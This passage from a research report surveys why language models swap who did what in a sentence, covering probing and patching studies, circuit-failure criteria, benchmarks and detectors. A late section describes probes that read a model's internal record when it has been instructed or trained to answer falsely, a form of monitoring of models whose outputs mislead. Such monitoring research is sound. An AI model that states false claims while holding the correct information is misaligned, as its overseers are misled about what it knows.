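It is also doubtful that the original sentences force a model to store two bindings on "food". The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found suggest another way to answer:

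1. The first "prepares" stores a link to Alice and a mark for the first sentence.
2. "Food" stores only the mark for the first sentence.
3. A question about what Alice prepares matches the first "prepares" and retrieves the sentence's mark.
4. The mark leads to "food".

The same route works for Bob, starting from the first "consumes". No token needs more than one binding, but the model must do two lookups in a row. Models may fail because they don't learn this route for such sentences, or because the second lookup is unreliable. The need for a second lookup would also explain why the controls are easier, since each event there ends on its own word and one lookup is enough. In Tang and colleagues' work with boxes, information was gathered late, which is another reason not to assume that everything must be on the object word beforehand.

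Bogdan and Lindsey write that the failures are "perhaps" a result of the slot's limits. The link between the unused slot and the wrong answers is a hypothesis, because their slot experiments used lists of traits, their behavioural test used pairs of events, and they didn't probe or patch the sentences that models failed on.

Patching could test this in an open-weight model that answers these questions correctly. The source prompt would swap the names: "Bob prepares and Alice consumes food. Alice prepares and Bob consumes drinks." A researcher would copy the vectors at "food" and "drinks" into the original prompt and keep all other vectors in the two sentences fixed. If each object word stores both events, all four answers should change. If it stores only the nearer event, only the answers about consuming should change. If it stores just a mark for the sentence, no answers should change.

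### How the successful models manage

Nobody knows how Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answer these questions. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. The models could compress "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" into two vectors that both fit on "food". They could put each person and verb in a shared slot on that token. Or they could spread the events over neighbouring tokens, with one on "food" and the other on the full stop, so that no token would hold two bindings.

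Gemini 3 Pro may also have used hidden reasoning. A model that reasons before answering can rewrite the hard sentence as two simple ones, which even most of the weaker models handle. Bogdan and Lindsey say that none of their analyses examine such reasoning, but they don't describe checking for it. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* notes that users can't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro. The paper therefore supplied the start of the model's answers and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

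Newer models have replaced both of the successful ones, but no published study appears to have repeated the test on them. The original format no longer works for some, because Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a prefilled answer, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The closest recent evidence comes from a different task: *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that this model is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that require several steps, when neither writes out its reasoning. If the difficulty with Alice and Bob lies in doing two lookups in a row, newer models may have less of it. A rerun could ask for a one-word answer to "What does Bob prepare?", as Bogdan and Lindsey do in their opening example, as long as it also checked for hidden reasoning.

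## Whether role-swap errors come from identifiable circuit failures

Researchers need to know which models make role-swap errors, and on which sentences, before they can trace the errors to a circuit. The earlier tests measured whether swapping two participants changed the probability of the verb, and didn't include questions about who did what.

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, borrowed sentences from experiments on people, such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served". In the reversed version, the owner forgot "which waitress the customer served". The words are the same, but customers rarely serve waitresses, so a model that takes the roles into account should give "served" a lower probability. The measure was surprisal, which is higher for less probable words:

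surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

If "served" has a probability of 1/8 in the original and 1/16 in the reversed version (invented numbers), its surprisal rises from 3 bits to 4, so the effect of the swap is 1 bit.

Lee and colleagues compared 120 sentence pairs in which two participants swapped roles with 120 pairs in which a new noun replaced one participant, as in "which illustrator the author had hired" and "which readers the author had hired". The seven models, all versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, responded more to a new noun than to swapped roles. The smallest GPT-2 didn't respond to the swap at all. Similarly, people's initial brain responses to the verb differ little when the roles are swapped, and the roles have an effect only later.

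The models responded most strongly to a third kind of change, from "the hearty meal was devoured" to "the hearty meal was devouring". People respond to both kinds of reversal alike, so Lee and colleagues infer that the models don't use one general mechanism for roles. But "devoured" and "devouring" are different words, and how often each follows "was" may explain part of the effect.

Lee and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. Ettinger (2020) found that BERT responds to role reversals, but less than people do. Kauf and colleagues (2023) found that models prefer "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher", but found such a preference only when one participant was living and the other wasn't.

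### Asking models directly

A weak response to a swap doesn't count as a role-swap error, because the model hasn't identified who did what. In newer studies, researchers ask models about the roles. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used implausible sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", followed by "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" A model that answers "yes" has swapped the roles. In some conditions, they put addition problems between the words, and the model had to either ignore them or solve them before answering.

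Solving the addition problems made GPT-4o worse at implausible sentences in four of the six constructions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but their accuracy stayed close to 100 percent. In GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, accuracy generally fell when the text contained the addition problems, whether or not the model had to solve them, so the interruptions alone may have caused the drop.

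A bias toward answering "yes" explains part of this, since GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more of these errors when the right answer was "no". But it can't explain everything, because in the same models the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew for both answers. The study is also weak evidence of how common such errors are, because Emura and Sugawara kept only models and constructions that did well without the additions.

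*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested open models that accept both images and text. Its sentences describe a man in red and a man in blue, and either could be the one pushing or carrying, so plausibility doesn't help identify the agent. One task used text alone and asked which man performs the action. The table gives accuracy for sentences that mention the patient first, as English passives do.

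| Model | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11% | 16% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 88% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 59% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88% | 88% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only 22 or 24 different sentences, so small differences mean little. But Qwen3-VL-8B got only 4 of 24 English passives right, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This shows that it systematically names the patient, which makes these some of the clearest role-swap errors on record.

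Qwen3-VL-8B did much better on English passives when it had to judge whether the sentence matched a picture. So a model that answers one question wrong may still be able to work out the roles. Larger models mostly solved the test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also generally scored high.

Some stronger models have had trouble with sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the boy washed the dog barked". In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), the best model tested, o1-preview, correctly answered 78 percent of questions like "Did the boy wash the dog?" A wrong "yes" treats the dog as the one being washed, which is a related error but not a role swap. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, so current models may do better.

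### Why shortcuts work so well

In most clauses, a reader doesn't need grammar to find the agent. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took verbs with their subjects and objects from ordinary English text and showed people each verb and its two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog". People picked the right agent about 89 percent of the time. Russian speakers scored 87 percent on a Russian version, and small neural networks given only word vectors reached a median of 87 percent across 30 languages.

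These figures include lucky guesses, because people had only two nouns to choose from. Suppose that word meaning settles the matter in a share k of clauses and people guess in the rest:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.89, so k = 0.78

On this assumption, about 22 percent of the clauses need grammar, twice the 11 percent one would infer from the 89 percent figure. The results for individual clauses fit this estimate. In the first English experiment, accuracy was above 80 percent on about 80 percent of clauses. Clauses about two living participants, such as "Petrarch meets Laura", were harder than most.

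Most English clauses with a subject and an object contain a pronoun, and forms like "she" and "him" often show which role the word has. When Mahowald and colleagues included these clauses, they estimated that people could tell the subject from the object without word order about 95 percent of the time. The same correction for guessing lowers this to about 89 percent.

A model that assigns roles by word meaning alone would therefore be right in most of its training text. But one clause in ten is still a huge number of examples for learning the grammar. Models probably learn to use both word meaning and grammar, and an error can occur when the two disagree.

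A second shortcut in English is to treat the first participant as the agent, which works in active sentences. The next table shows the result of each shortcut for the sentences about the cocktail.

| Sentence | Right agent | First participant | More plausible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bartender blended the cocktail. | bartender | bartender | bartender |
| The cocktail was blended by the bartender. | bartender | cocktail | bartender |
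| The cocktail blended the bartender. | cocktail | cocktail | bartender |
| The bartender was blended by the cocktail. | cocktail | bartender | bartender |

Both shortcuts give the wrong answer only on the last sentence. GPT-4o often failed on such sentences when it also had to do arithmetic, as well as on ones like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", where the main words, read in order, also suggest a plausible event. Plausibility can't explain the errors about the men in red and blue, which fit the first-participant shortcut, at least in English.

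### Four places where a swap could arise

Suppose a model is given "The author was saved by the lawyer" and answers "the author" when asked who did the saving. It may never have recorded the lawyer as the agent, or it may have recorded this but failed to retrieve it. It may also have retrieved the lawyer, but a shortcut favouring the author may have outweighed it. In a text with several events, the model may instead have to store information about two events at one word, as it might at "food" in the sentences about Alice and Bob, and the two may interfere.

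Probing and patching should give different results in each case.

| Cause | Probe at the end of the sentence | Probe at the last token, just before the answer | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role not recorded | doesn't find the right agent | doesn't find the right agent | patching in sentence vectors that record the roles correctly |
| Role not retrieved | finds the right agent | doesn't find the right agent | patching the output of the heads that retrieve the agent |
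| Role outvoted | finds the right agent | finds the right agent | removing the effect of the shortcut |
| Two events compete | finds the agent of one event but not the other | finds the agent of one event but not the other | removing the other event from the shared word |

These predictions assume a probe that works on the same constructions when the model answers correctly. Otherwise, the probe may fail because of its own limits rather than because of a fault in the model. A successful patch can also mislead. If the heads that retrieve the agent are weak, they might retrieve an unusually strong record but miss an ordinary one, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the original record was missing. One control is to patch in a record from another sentence on which the model also failed. If the original record is intact, this patch shouldn't correct the answer.

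A single model could also make several kinds of error, and averages over many prompts can hide this mixture, so researchers have to classify the errors one by one.

### What would prove a circuit failure

A circuit failure is a narrower claim than any row of the table, because it says which component went wrong. Four conditions together would make a convincing case:

1. The component's output differs between right and wrong answers on closely matched sentences.
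2. Replacing its output in a wrong run with its output from a matched right run corrects the answer.
3. The reverse replacement makes the model swap the roles, instead of naming a third person or producing nonsense.
4. Both replacements also work on constructions that the researchers didn't use to find the component.

The difference in the first condition isn't enough, because it could be a consequence of the error. The repair isn't enough either, because a patch close to the output can correct almost any answer by carrying the right word. Patching before the question avoids this problem. When the component acts after the question, the right run can use different names, so that a patch that merely copies the answer will produce a name from that run.

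A patch can also fix every passive sentence but break every active one, if it just favours the second person mentioned. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found a similar problem with prompts. They asked models questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, which requires taking the car. Four prompting methods that encouraged more careful thought, such as listing preconditions first, raised accuracy by an average of 1 to 4 points. But their figures imply that accuracy fell by 38 to 46 points on matched questions without the requirement. The models had mostly become more likely to apply the requirement even where it didn't hold.

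### How the evidence compares

No published study appears to meet all four conditions for a role-swap error. The table lists the closest results from earlier in the report.

| Study | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Denning and colleagues | one BERT head attends more to agents | any intervention, and any errors |
| Dawlah and colleagues | removing some directions at the noun causes wrong answers about roles in one model | a specific component, and a repair |
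| Aljaafari and colleagues | compact sets of components for instruments, places and similar roles | agents and patients, and wrong answers |
| Trinley and colleagues | removing one head raises pronoun accuracy from 46 to 90 percent in one model | a clear account of what the head does |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | answers come from neighbouring facts in long lists | errors that occur without patching |
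| Bogdan and Lindsey | models confuse who prepares what when two subjects share an object | any look inside the model at these sentences |
| Tang and colleagues | erasing a "removed" tag corrects up to 73 percent of one model's errors in a given situation | people and roles |

Tang and colleagues come closest to the standard. They predict which prompts should fail, find the fault in ordinary runs and correct many of the errors. Nothing rules out a similar analysis for roles, and Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on passive sentences would be a good place to start, because they are frequent and the model's weights are public.

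Some results indicate where such an analysis should look first. In Dawlah and colleagues' work on Qwen3.6-27B, a probe read the right roles from the end of the sentence 98.9 percent of the time, but the model answered only 79 percent of the role questions correctly. If both figures cover the same sentences, the probe found the right role in at least about 95 percent of the model's errors (19.9 of 21 percentage points), even if every probe failure coincided with a wrong answer from the model. In Gemma-3-12B, where the model's accuracy was 88.3 percent and the probe's was 97.5 percent, the same calculation gives at least about 79 percent.

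This suggests that most of these models' errors arise after the roles are encoded in the sentence's vectors. A linear probe can only add up separate clues, so it could succeed only if the model had already combined them in the vector. For example, the doctor is the agent if mentioned first in an active sentence or second in a passive one, so neither the order nor the construction is informative by itself. However, this combination may be a by-product that no later layer uses.

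In some of these cases, plausibility could have overridden the role information. One of the pairs is a doctor and a nurse, and a model may assign a higher probability to the doctor doing the treating. If so, errors should cluster on sentences in which the nurse treats the doctor, but Dawlah and colleagues don't report errors by sentence. They propose a useful next experiment: copying in the vector from the same position in the sentence with the opposite roles.

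Abtahi and Maksud report a clearer case of correct role information being outweighed by another signal. With Japanese sentences that mention the patient first, InternVL3.5-8B identified the agent in the text every time and the agent in the picture 99.4 percent of the time, but was only 54.5 percent accurate when asked whether the two matched. It accepted 99.4 percent of the matching sentences but also 90.3 percent of the mismatched ones. Requiring a higher score for "yes", with a threshold set on other actions, raised accuracy to 87.8 percent. The model's scores therefore contained much of the right information, but a bias towards "yes" hid it, and nobody has traced that bias to a component.

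Lee and colleagues also argue that the models they tested identified the roles but made little use of them. In the smallest GPT-2, they picked the head that attended most from the verb to its subject. It gave the subject 53 percent of its attention and the object less than 20 percent, whether or not the roles were swapped. But in these sentences the subject is also the noun closest to the verb, so a head that attends to the nearest noun would give the same result. Attention from the verb also comes too late to affect the verb's surprisal, because GPT-2 computes the probability of "served" before it reads the word.

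Two studies outside role assignment patched or steered models that had answered wrongly. One of them, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), examined errors in which a model picks the wrong candidate from a text. In three model families, patching activations from correct runs into incorrect ones showed that late attention layers restored the right binding and late MLP layers corrupted it. In Gemma, one head contributed to the wrong binding and another counteracted a preference for recent items. An account of role swaps would need this kind of detail. However, a patch to a late attention layer may carry the answer itself, so the result doesn't show that the restored signal is a binding.

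Ravulapalli and colleagues improved accuracy by steering models towards a probe's answer, so the models made at least some errors despite having usable information. But when a model was wrong, the probe was right only about 32 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. This result gives no reason to assume that every binding error is a retrieval failure.

### If there are several routes to the same answer

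The search for a faulty component assumes that one component matters enough to cause an error. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each fact, they searched for a minimal set of layers sufficient to process the name. In the layers they skipped, they fed in another person's vectors, such as those for Bill Gates.

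The layers in these sets were often not consecutive. For 80 percent of the facts in Llama and 83 percent in Qwen, a second set of layers also worked. For about a third of the facts, joining the beginning of one set to the end of the other worked too. If role assignment is similarly redundant, damaging one component may change nothing, and a swap may have no single cause.

But redundancy should also make errors rarer. Suppose a model has two independent, equally reliable routes to the agent, and either one is enough. To produce Qwen3.6-27B's 21 percent error rate, each route would have to fail 46 percent of the time, since 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21. Errors this common are more likely to come from a fault that affects both routes, such as an error in the record they both read or a shortcut that outweighs them.

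Redundancy also affects the four conditions unequally. Damage tests would have to disable several components together, but repair tests should still work, because restoring one route would be enough. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use the longer second route in ordinary runs. They also studied facts stored in the weights, while a model has to work out roles from the prompt. A model also works out subject–verb agreement from the prompt, and the main route that Yao and colleagues found for it was compact.

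### If probes read the wrong directions

The estimate that 95 percent of Qwen's errors occur despite a readable role depends on the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a probe can read a property accurately from directions that the model doesn't use. They studied linear regression, where the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the vectors is

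w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between that direction and the property, σ² is the variance of the vectors along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction that barely varies can get a large weight from a slight, accidental covariance. The table shows this with invented numbers.

| Direction | cov | σ² | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ/n = 1 |
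|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Not used by the model | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The unpenalised probe points almost entirely along the unused direction, and steering along it would do nothing.

Emneby and colleagues found that the probe that best fitted people's birth years in Llama-2-7B was not the best one for changing the model's answers. They replaced the part of one person's vector along the probe's direction with the corresponding part of another person's vector. The probe fitted best when trained with no penalty, but the replacement then left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalty, the error fell to 7.1, slightly above the 6.4 reached with a direction trained specifically to change the answer. The results come from this one language model and a toy transformer, and the theory doesn't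 cover logistic probes, which are more common.

Dawlah and colleagues fitted their probe by linear regression on the labels +1 and −1, with a regularization penalty. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions, but Dawlah and colleagues didn't do this. The role information their probe found may therefore be in a form that no later layer uses. If so, the role-swap errors should be classed with those in which the model never recorded the roles in a usable form.

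A researcher can check this without a probe. Suppose the model wrongly answers "the author" when asked who did the saving but correctly answers "the lawyer" when asked who the rescuer was. The question comes after the sentence, so in a left-to-right model the sentence's vectors are the same in both runs. Since the model answered the second question correctly, those vectors must have contained enough information for the right answer, and the error must come from how the model processed the first question. The second question also has to ask for the agent, because a model that always names the first person would answer "Who was saved?" correctly by accident.

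### If the information is present but unused

Li and colleagues combined a probe with patching to distinguish information a model lacks from information it has but doesn't use. In Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, probes identified whether a hidden requirement applied with 94.5 and 88 percent accuracy, respectively, though differences in wording between the two kinds of prompt may have helped. The researchers then took the last token's vector from a prompt that stated the requirement outright, copied it into the ordinary prompt, and measured how far this moved the log-probability of the right answer relative to the tempting wrong one.

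In Qwen3-14B, the patch moved the difference by 6.4 towards the right answer. On matched questions without the requirement, it moved the difference by only 0.8, in the other direction. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch moved the difference by 0.07. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B contains the information but doesn't use it to produce its answer. If the same is true of role swaps, a researcher could find the right agent represented inside the model and still be unable to correct the answer by patching that representation.

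A simpler explanation for the GPT-OSS-20B result may be that the score was taken too early. The model normally reasons before it answers, so a score taken at the end of the prompt may not reflect its eventual decision, and the patch would then reveal little. Even before the patch, the difference was close to zero, at 0.49 with the requirement and 0.05 without it, although the model answers 77 and 87 percent of these questions correctly.

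A circuit failure could also leave correct information unused. If the record of the lawyer is correct but the heads that should retrieve it attend to the author instead, the fault is in those heads, and patching the record does not repair them. Li and colleagues patched only one layer at one token, and they acknowledge that a wider patch might have worked. To find the cause of a role swap, researchers would have to patch both the record and the components that read it.

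## Detecting false claims about who did what

A reader who has the source can catch a role-swap error without knowing which part of the model caused it. Automatic checkers have a harder time, because every word of the false claim may appear in the source. Suppose a source contains "The author was saved by the lawyer" and a summary contains "The author saved the lawyer." A checker that looks for people, dates or events in the summary that are missing from the source finds nothing wrong. Comparing sentence vectors may not help either. In experiments by Denning and colleagues, swapping the roles changed a sentence's vector less than rewriting the sentence in the passive voice without changing its meaning.

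### A shortcut that accepts reversals

Many checkers build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. Such a model would infer from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that "The doctor paid the actor."

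The HANS test has 1,000 sentence pairs of each kind, in which either person could plausibly fill either role. BERT was trained on MNLI, a standard collection of inference examples, and then tested on HANS.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | yes | 100% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | no | 0% |
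| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | no | 0% |

On MNLI itself, BERT was right 84 percent of the time. The shortcut barely lowers accuracy there, because it applies to only 2,419 training examples, about 0.6 percent of the total, and gives the right answer in 2,158 of them. Half of the exceptions contain a negation, which a model can learn to treat separately.

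Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data mostly fixed the problem. BERT rejected every reversed active sentence even when the added examples included none. But when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen left the true passives out of the added examples and kept the false ones, BERT rejected every true passive. It had probably learned to reject the hypothesis whenever the premise was passive, without working out who did what.

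BERT models still have this weakness under standard training. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT rejected only 9.5 percent of the false HANS pairs that reuse the premise's words, and the best method for removing the shortcut raised this to 55 percent. Both figures are averages over five kinds of pairs, including the two in the table. The rate for reversals could be lower than 9.5 percent, because in 2019 BERT averaged 16 percent across all five kinds but scored zero on both kinds of reversal.

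Large language models do much better. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 with four prompts, and it rejected 99 to 100 percent of false pairs of this type. GPT-3.5-Turbo rejected 39 to 84 percent, depending on the prompt. Part of that difference came from how readily the model accepted any pair, true or false, since it accepted 93 percent of the true pairs with the prompt that gave 39 percent and 70 percent with the prompt that gave 84.

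Short pairs like these are therefore no longer a hard test for strong models. But a good score on general inference tests doesn't necessarily show that a model identifies roles. Removing the nouns from MNLI removes most of the information about who did what, yet *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o kept 56 percent of its above-chance performance without them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 percent.

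Giving the model an explicit description of the roles doesn't necessarily help. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) added a graph of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt. On HANS, the model then rejected too many pairs, because the graphs emphasized small differences between similar sentences.

### The matched-reversal test

BERT's rejection of true passives shows why testing only reversals isn't enough. A test should have the detector judge each true claim along with its reversal, its passive and its reversed passive. The table shows what four simple strategies would do for the source "The lawyer saved the author."

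| Strategy | The lawyer saved the author. (true) | The author saved the lawyer. (false) | The author was saved by the lawyer. (true) | The lawyer was saved by the author. (false) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the people and the action occur in the source | accept | accept | accept | accept | 2 of 4 |
| Check that the people come in the same order | accept | reject | reject | accept | 2 of 4 |
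| Reject any change of wording | accept | reject | reject | reject | 3 of 4 |
| Compare the roles | accept | reject | accept | reject | 4 of 4 |

The third strategy catches every swap without identifying roles. Real checkers can have a similar fault. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), the scores of a checker called AlignScore fell sharply on legal texts when a summary was paraphrased without changing its meaning. The detector should therefore be counted as passing a set only if it judges all four claims correctly, which guessing would achieve once in 16 sets.

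The test should also use the reversed event as a source, so that each claim is true once and false once. A detector that ignores the source and judges only whether the claim sounds plausible would then be right exactly half the time. Both events should also appear as passive sources, because the retrained BERT failed on those. Some of the people and constructions should be absent from the detector's training data, because Dawlah and colleagues' probe was almost perfect on familiar pairs of people but failed on new ones.

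A matched set can be informative even when the model answers every question correctly. For example, Dawlah and colleagues asked a model "Who treated someone?" after each of four sentences and compared the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer". A positive number means the model preferred "doctor".

| Sentence | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
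| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The average is +3.4, so the model leans towards "doctor" regardless of the roles. If the lean were 1.1 stronger, the model would make a role-swap error on the third sentence. A test in which doctors were always the ones treating would not reveal this.

### What existing benchmarks count

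No benchmark of summaries or retrieved documents appears to report a rate for pure role swaps in recent models. *CONFIT* (2021) gives an example of such a swap, in which a summary says "Darlene asked Mohit about the test" when Mohit asked Darlene. But the usual error labels combine swaps with other mistakes. The "subject object error" in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) also covers participants that a summary adds or leaves out. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) defines the widely used label "entity error" to cover any wrong subject or object.

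*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) gives the closest figure for naturally occurring errors. Annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. One of their labels, speaker misattribution, applies when a summary swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one. Annotators found errors at the level of speakers and turns in 24 percent of the summaries. That category also includes turns in the wrong order, so speaker misattribution affected at most 24 percent.

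Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, inserted errors into correct claims and asked models to name the type of error. GPT-5 correctly identified 57 percent of entity errors, o3 62 percent and GPT-4.1 76 percent, while two checkers trained for the task reached 90 and 92 percent. These figures say little about role swaps, for several reasons:

- The first three percentages equal 12, 13 and 16 out of 21, so they probably rest on only 21 examples.
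- A model that noticed the error but gave it the wrong label scored nothing.
- The category includes phrases shortened until they became false, and a swapped-in entity could be anyone or anything of the right kind in the document, not just the other participant.

GPT-5 also recognised only 41 percent of the correct claims as correct, so its problem wasn't simply that it missed errors.

The newest of these benchmarks, HaluCheck, has a "misattribution" category for facts moved from one person, organisation or place to another. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2026) reports about 84 percent accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro across all the altered factual texts and between 50 and 70 percent for most other models. An answer of "uncertain" earns half credit, so a model that always gave it would score 50 percent. The test also relies on the model's knowledge of the world, so a wrong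 answer may reflect missing knowledge rather than misread roles.

Pure swaps may also have become a smaller share of errors. According to *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), older summarizers tended to swap entities, while large language models make more complex misattributions.

### How a high score can hide a failure on swaps

If swaps are rare, they barely affect a detector's overall score. Researchers often measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If a share p of the false claims are swaps, the overall figure is a weighted average:

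AUROC = (1 − p) · AUROC(other errors) + p · AUROC(swaps)

In this example, with invented numbers, 5 percent of the false claims are swaps and the detector scores 0.91 on the other errors.

| Performance on swaps | AUROC on swaps | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Every swap looks safer than every true claim | 0.0 | 0.86 |

The overall score differs by only 0.05 between the best and worst possible performance on swaps. The last row is an extreme case, but a detector could well do worse than chance on swaps. Swaps reuse the source's words, while true claims often paraphrase them, so a detector that relies on shared words would flag swaps less often than true claims.

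Accuracy can also mislead because a detector that accepts every claim scores 50 percent on a test set split evenly between true claims and role reversals, even though it catches none of the reversals.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) shows how a low overall error rate can hide a specific weakness, though not one about roles. It tested models with questions about simple grid-based game worlds. Kimi K2.6 was wrong 9.3 percent of the time overall but 47.4 percent of the time on questions about cause and effect.

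### Reading propositions from a model's vectors

The detectors described so far examine the finished text. Another approach is to decode the model's internal representation of the source and compare it with the model's output. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt extended Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding vectors to do this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). For the input "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", their method extracts the propositions LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

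They used Tulu-2-13B, a model with 40 layers, and texts that give two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods. The method has three steps:

1. Four domain probes read the vector at each token in layer 20. One looks for names, one for countries, one for jobs and one for foods. Each compares the vector with a stored direction for every word it knows and picks the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
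2. For each country, job or food it finds, the method measures how strongly that token is bound to each name.
3. It pairs the attribute with the name that has the highest score.

The score in the second step compares two tokens' vectors within a binding subspace, a small set of directions that carry the binding vectors:

d(s, t) = Z(s)ᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z(t)

Z(s) and Z(t) are the two tokens' vectors in layer 15. Multiplying by Uᵀ keeps only their components in the subspace, and S² gives more weight to the directions that matter most for binding. As a small invented example, let the subspace have two directions with weights 4 and 1. If Alice's components are (1, 0), Bob's are (0, 1) and Laos's are (0.9, 0.1), then:

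d(Alice, Laos) = 4 × 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0 × 0.1 = 3.6

d(Bob, Laos) = 4 × 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

The method therefore pairs Laos with Alice.

To find the subspace, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two pairs' binding vectors, which left the model at chance on who lived where. They then defined F(x, y) as the model's probability of the right answer when a small vector x is added to a name and a small vector y to a country. F rises above one half if x and y match. The second derivative of F with respect to x and y gives a matrix whose strongest directions form the subspace. Fifty of the model's 5,120 dimensions were enough. Swapping two names' components in those dimensions made the model swap its answers about the two people.

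### When the probes are right and the answer is wrong

The next table compares the probes with asking the model directly. Each text contains six propositions, and the percentages show how often a method got all six right. The overlap score is less strict: the number of propositions in both the extracted set and the true set, divided by the number in either.

| Text | Probes: all six right | Asking: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: overlap |
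|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

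Under ordinary conditions, asking the model works at least as well as using the probes. The probes are useful when something makes the model answer wrongly. An instruction to "always answer the opposite" made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the probes. After the model had learned to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, the probes still recovered most of the propositions, although they rarely recovered every proposition in a text.

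Most errors on the stories come from recognising words rather than pairing them. The four domain probes were right on 99, 92, 88 and 85 percent of the stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right on 68 percent, so the pairing step would account only for the drop from 68 to 55 percent.

Feng and colleagues also tested texts that gave people's genders and jobs, some of them contrary to stereotype. The probes were much less biased than the model's answers, but still biased. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect both how the model records the text and how it answers from that record.

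### Why these probes don't cover agents and patients

All three relations connect a person with a country, a job or a food. The method infers the relation from the kind of attribute it finds, and the direction is clear because Alice can live in Laos but not the reverse. In "The lawyer saved the author," both nouns refer to people, so their types don't show which relation connects them or who acted on whom.

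The similarity score is also symmetric:

d(lawyer, author) = d(author, lawyer)

A score that treats the two tokens the same, like a shared binding mark, can link two people to the same event but can't show which one saved the other. A score that treats the tokens differently could represent direction if the model's vectors contain it. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of roles to future work, and no published follow-up appears to have added directed relations between two people.

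Longer texts would be another difficulty. With three people, the score didn't clearly separate the second person's facts from the third's.

### Grounding probes

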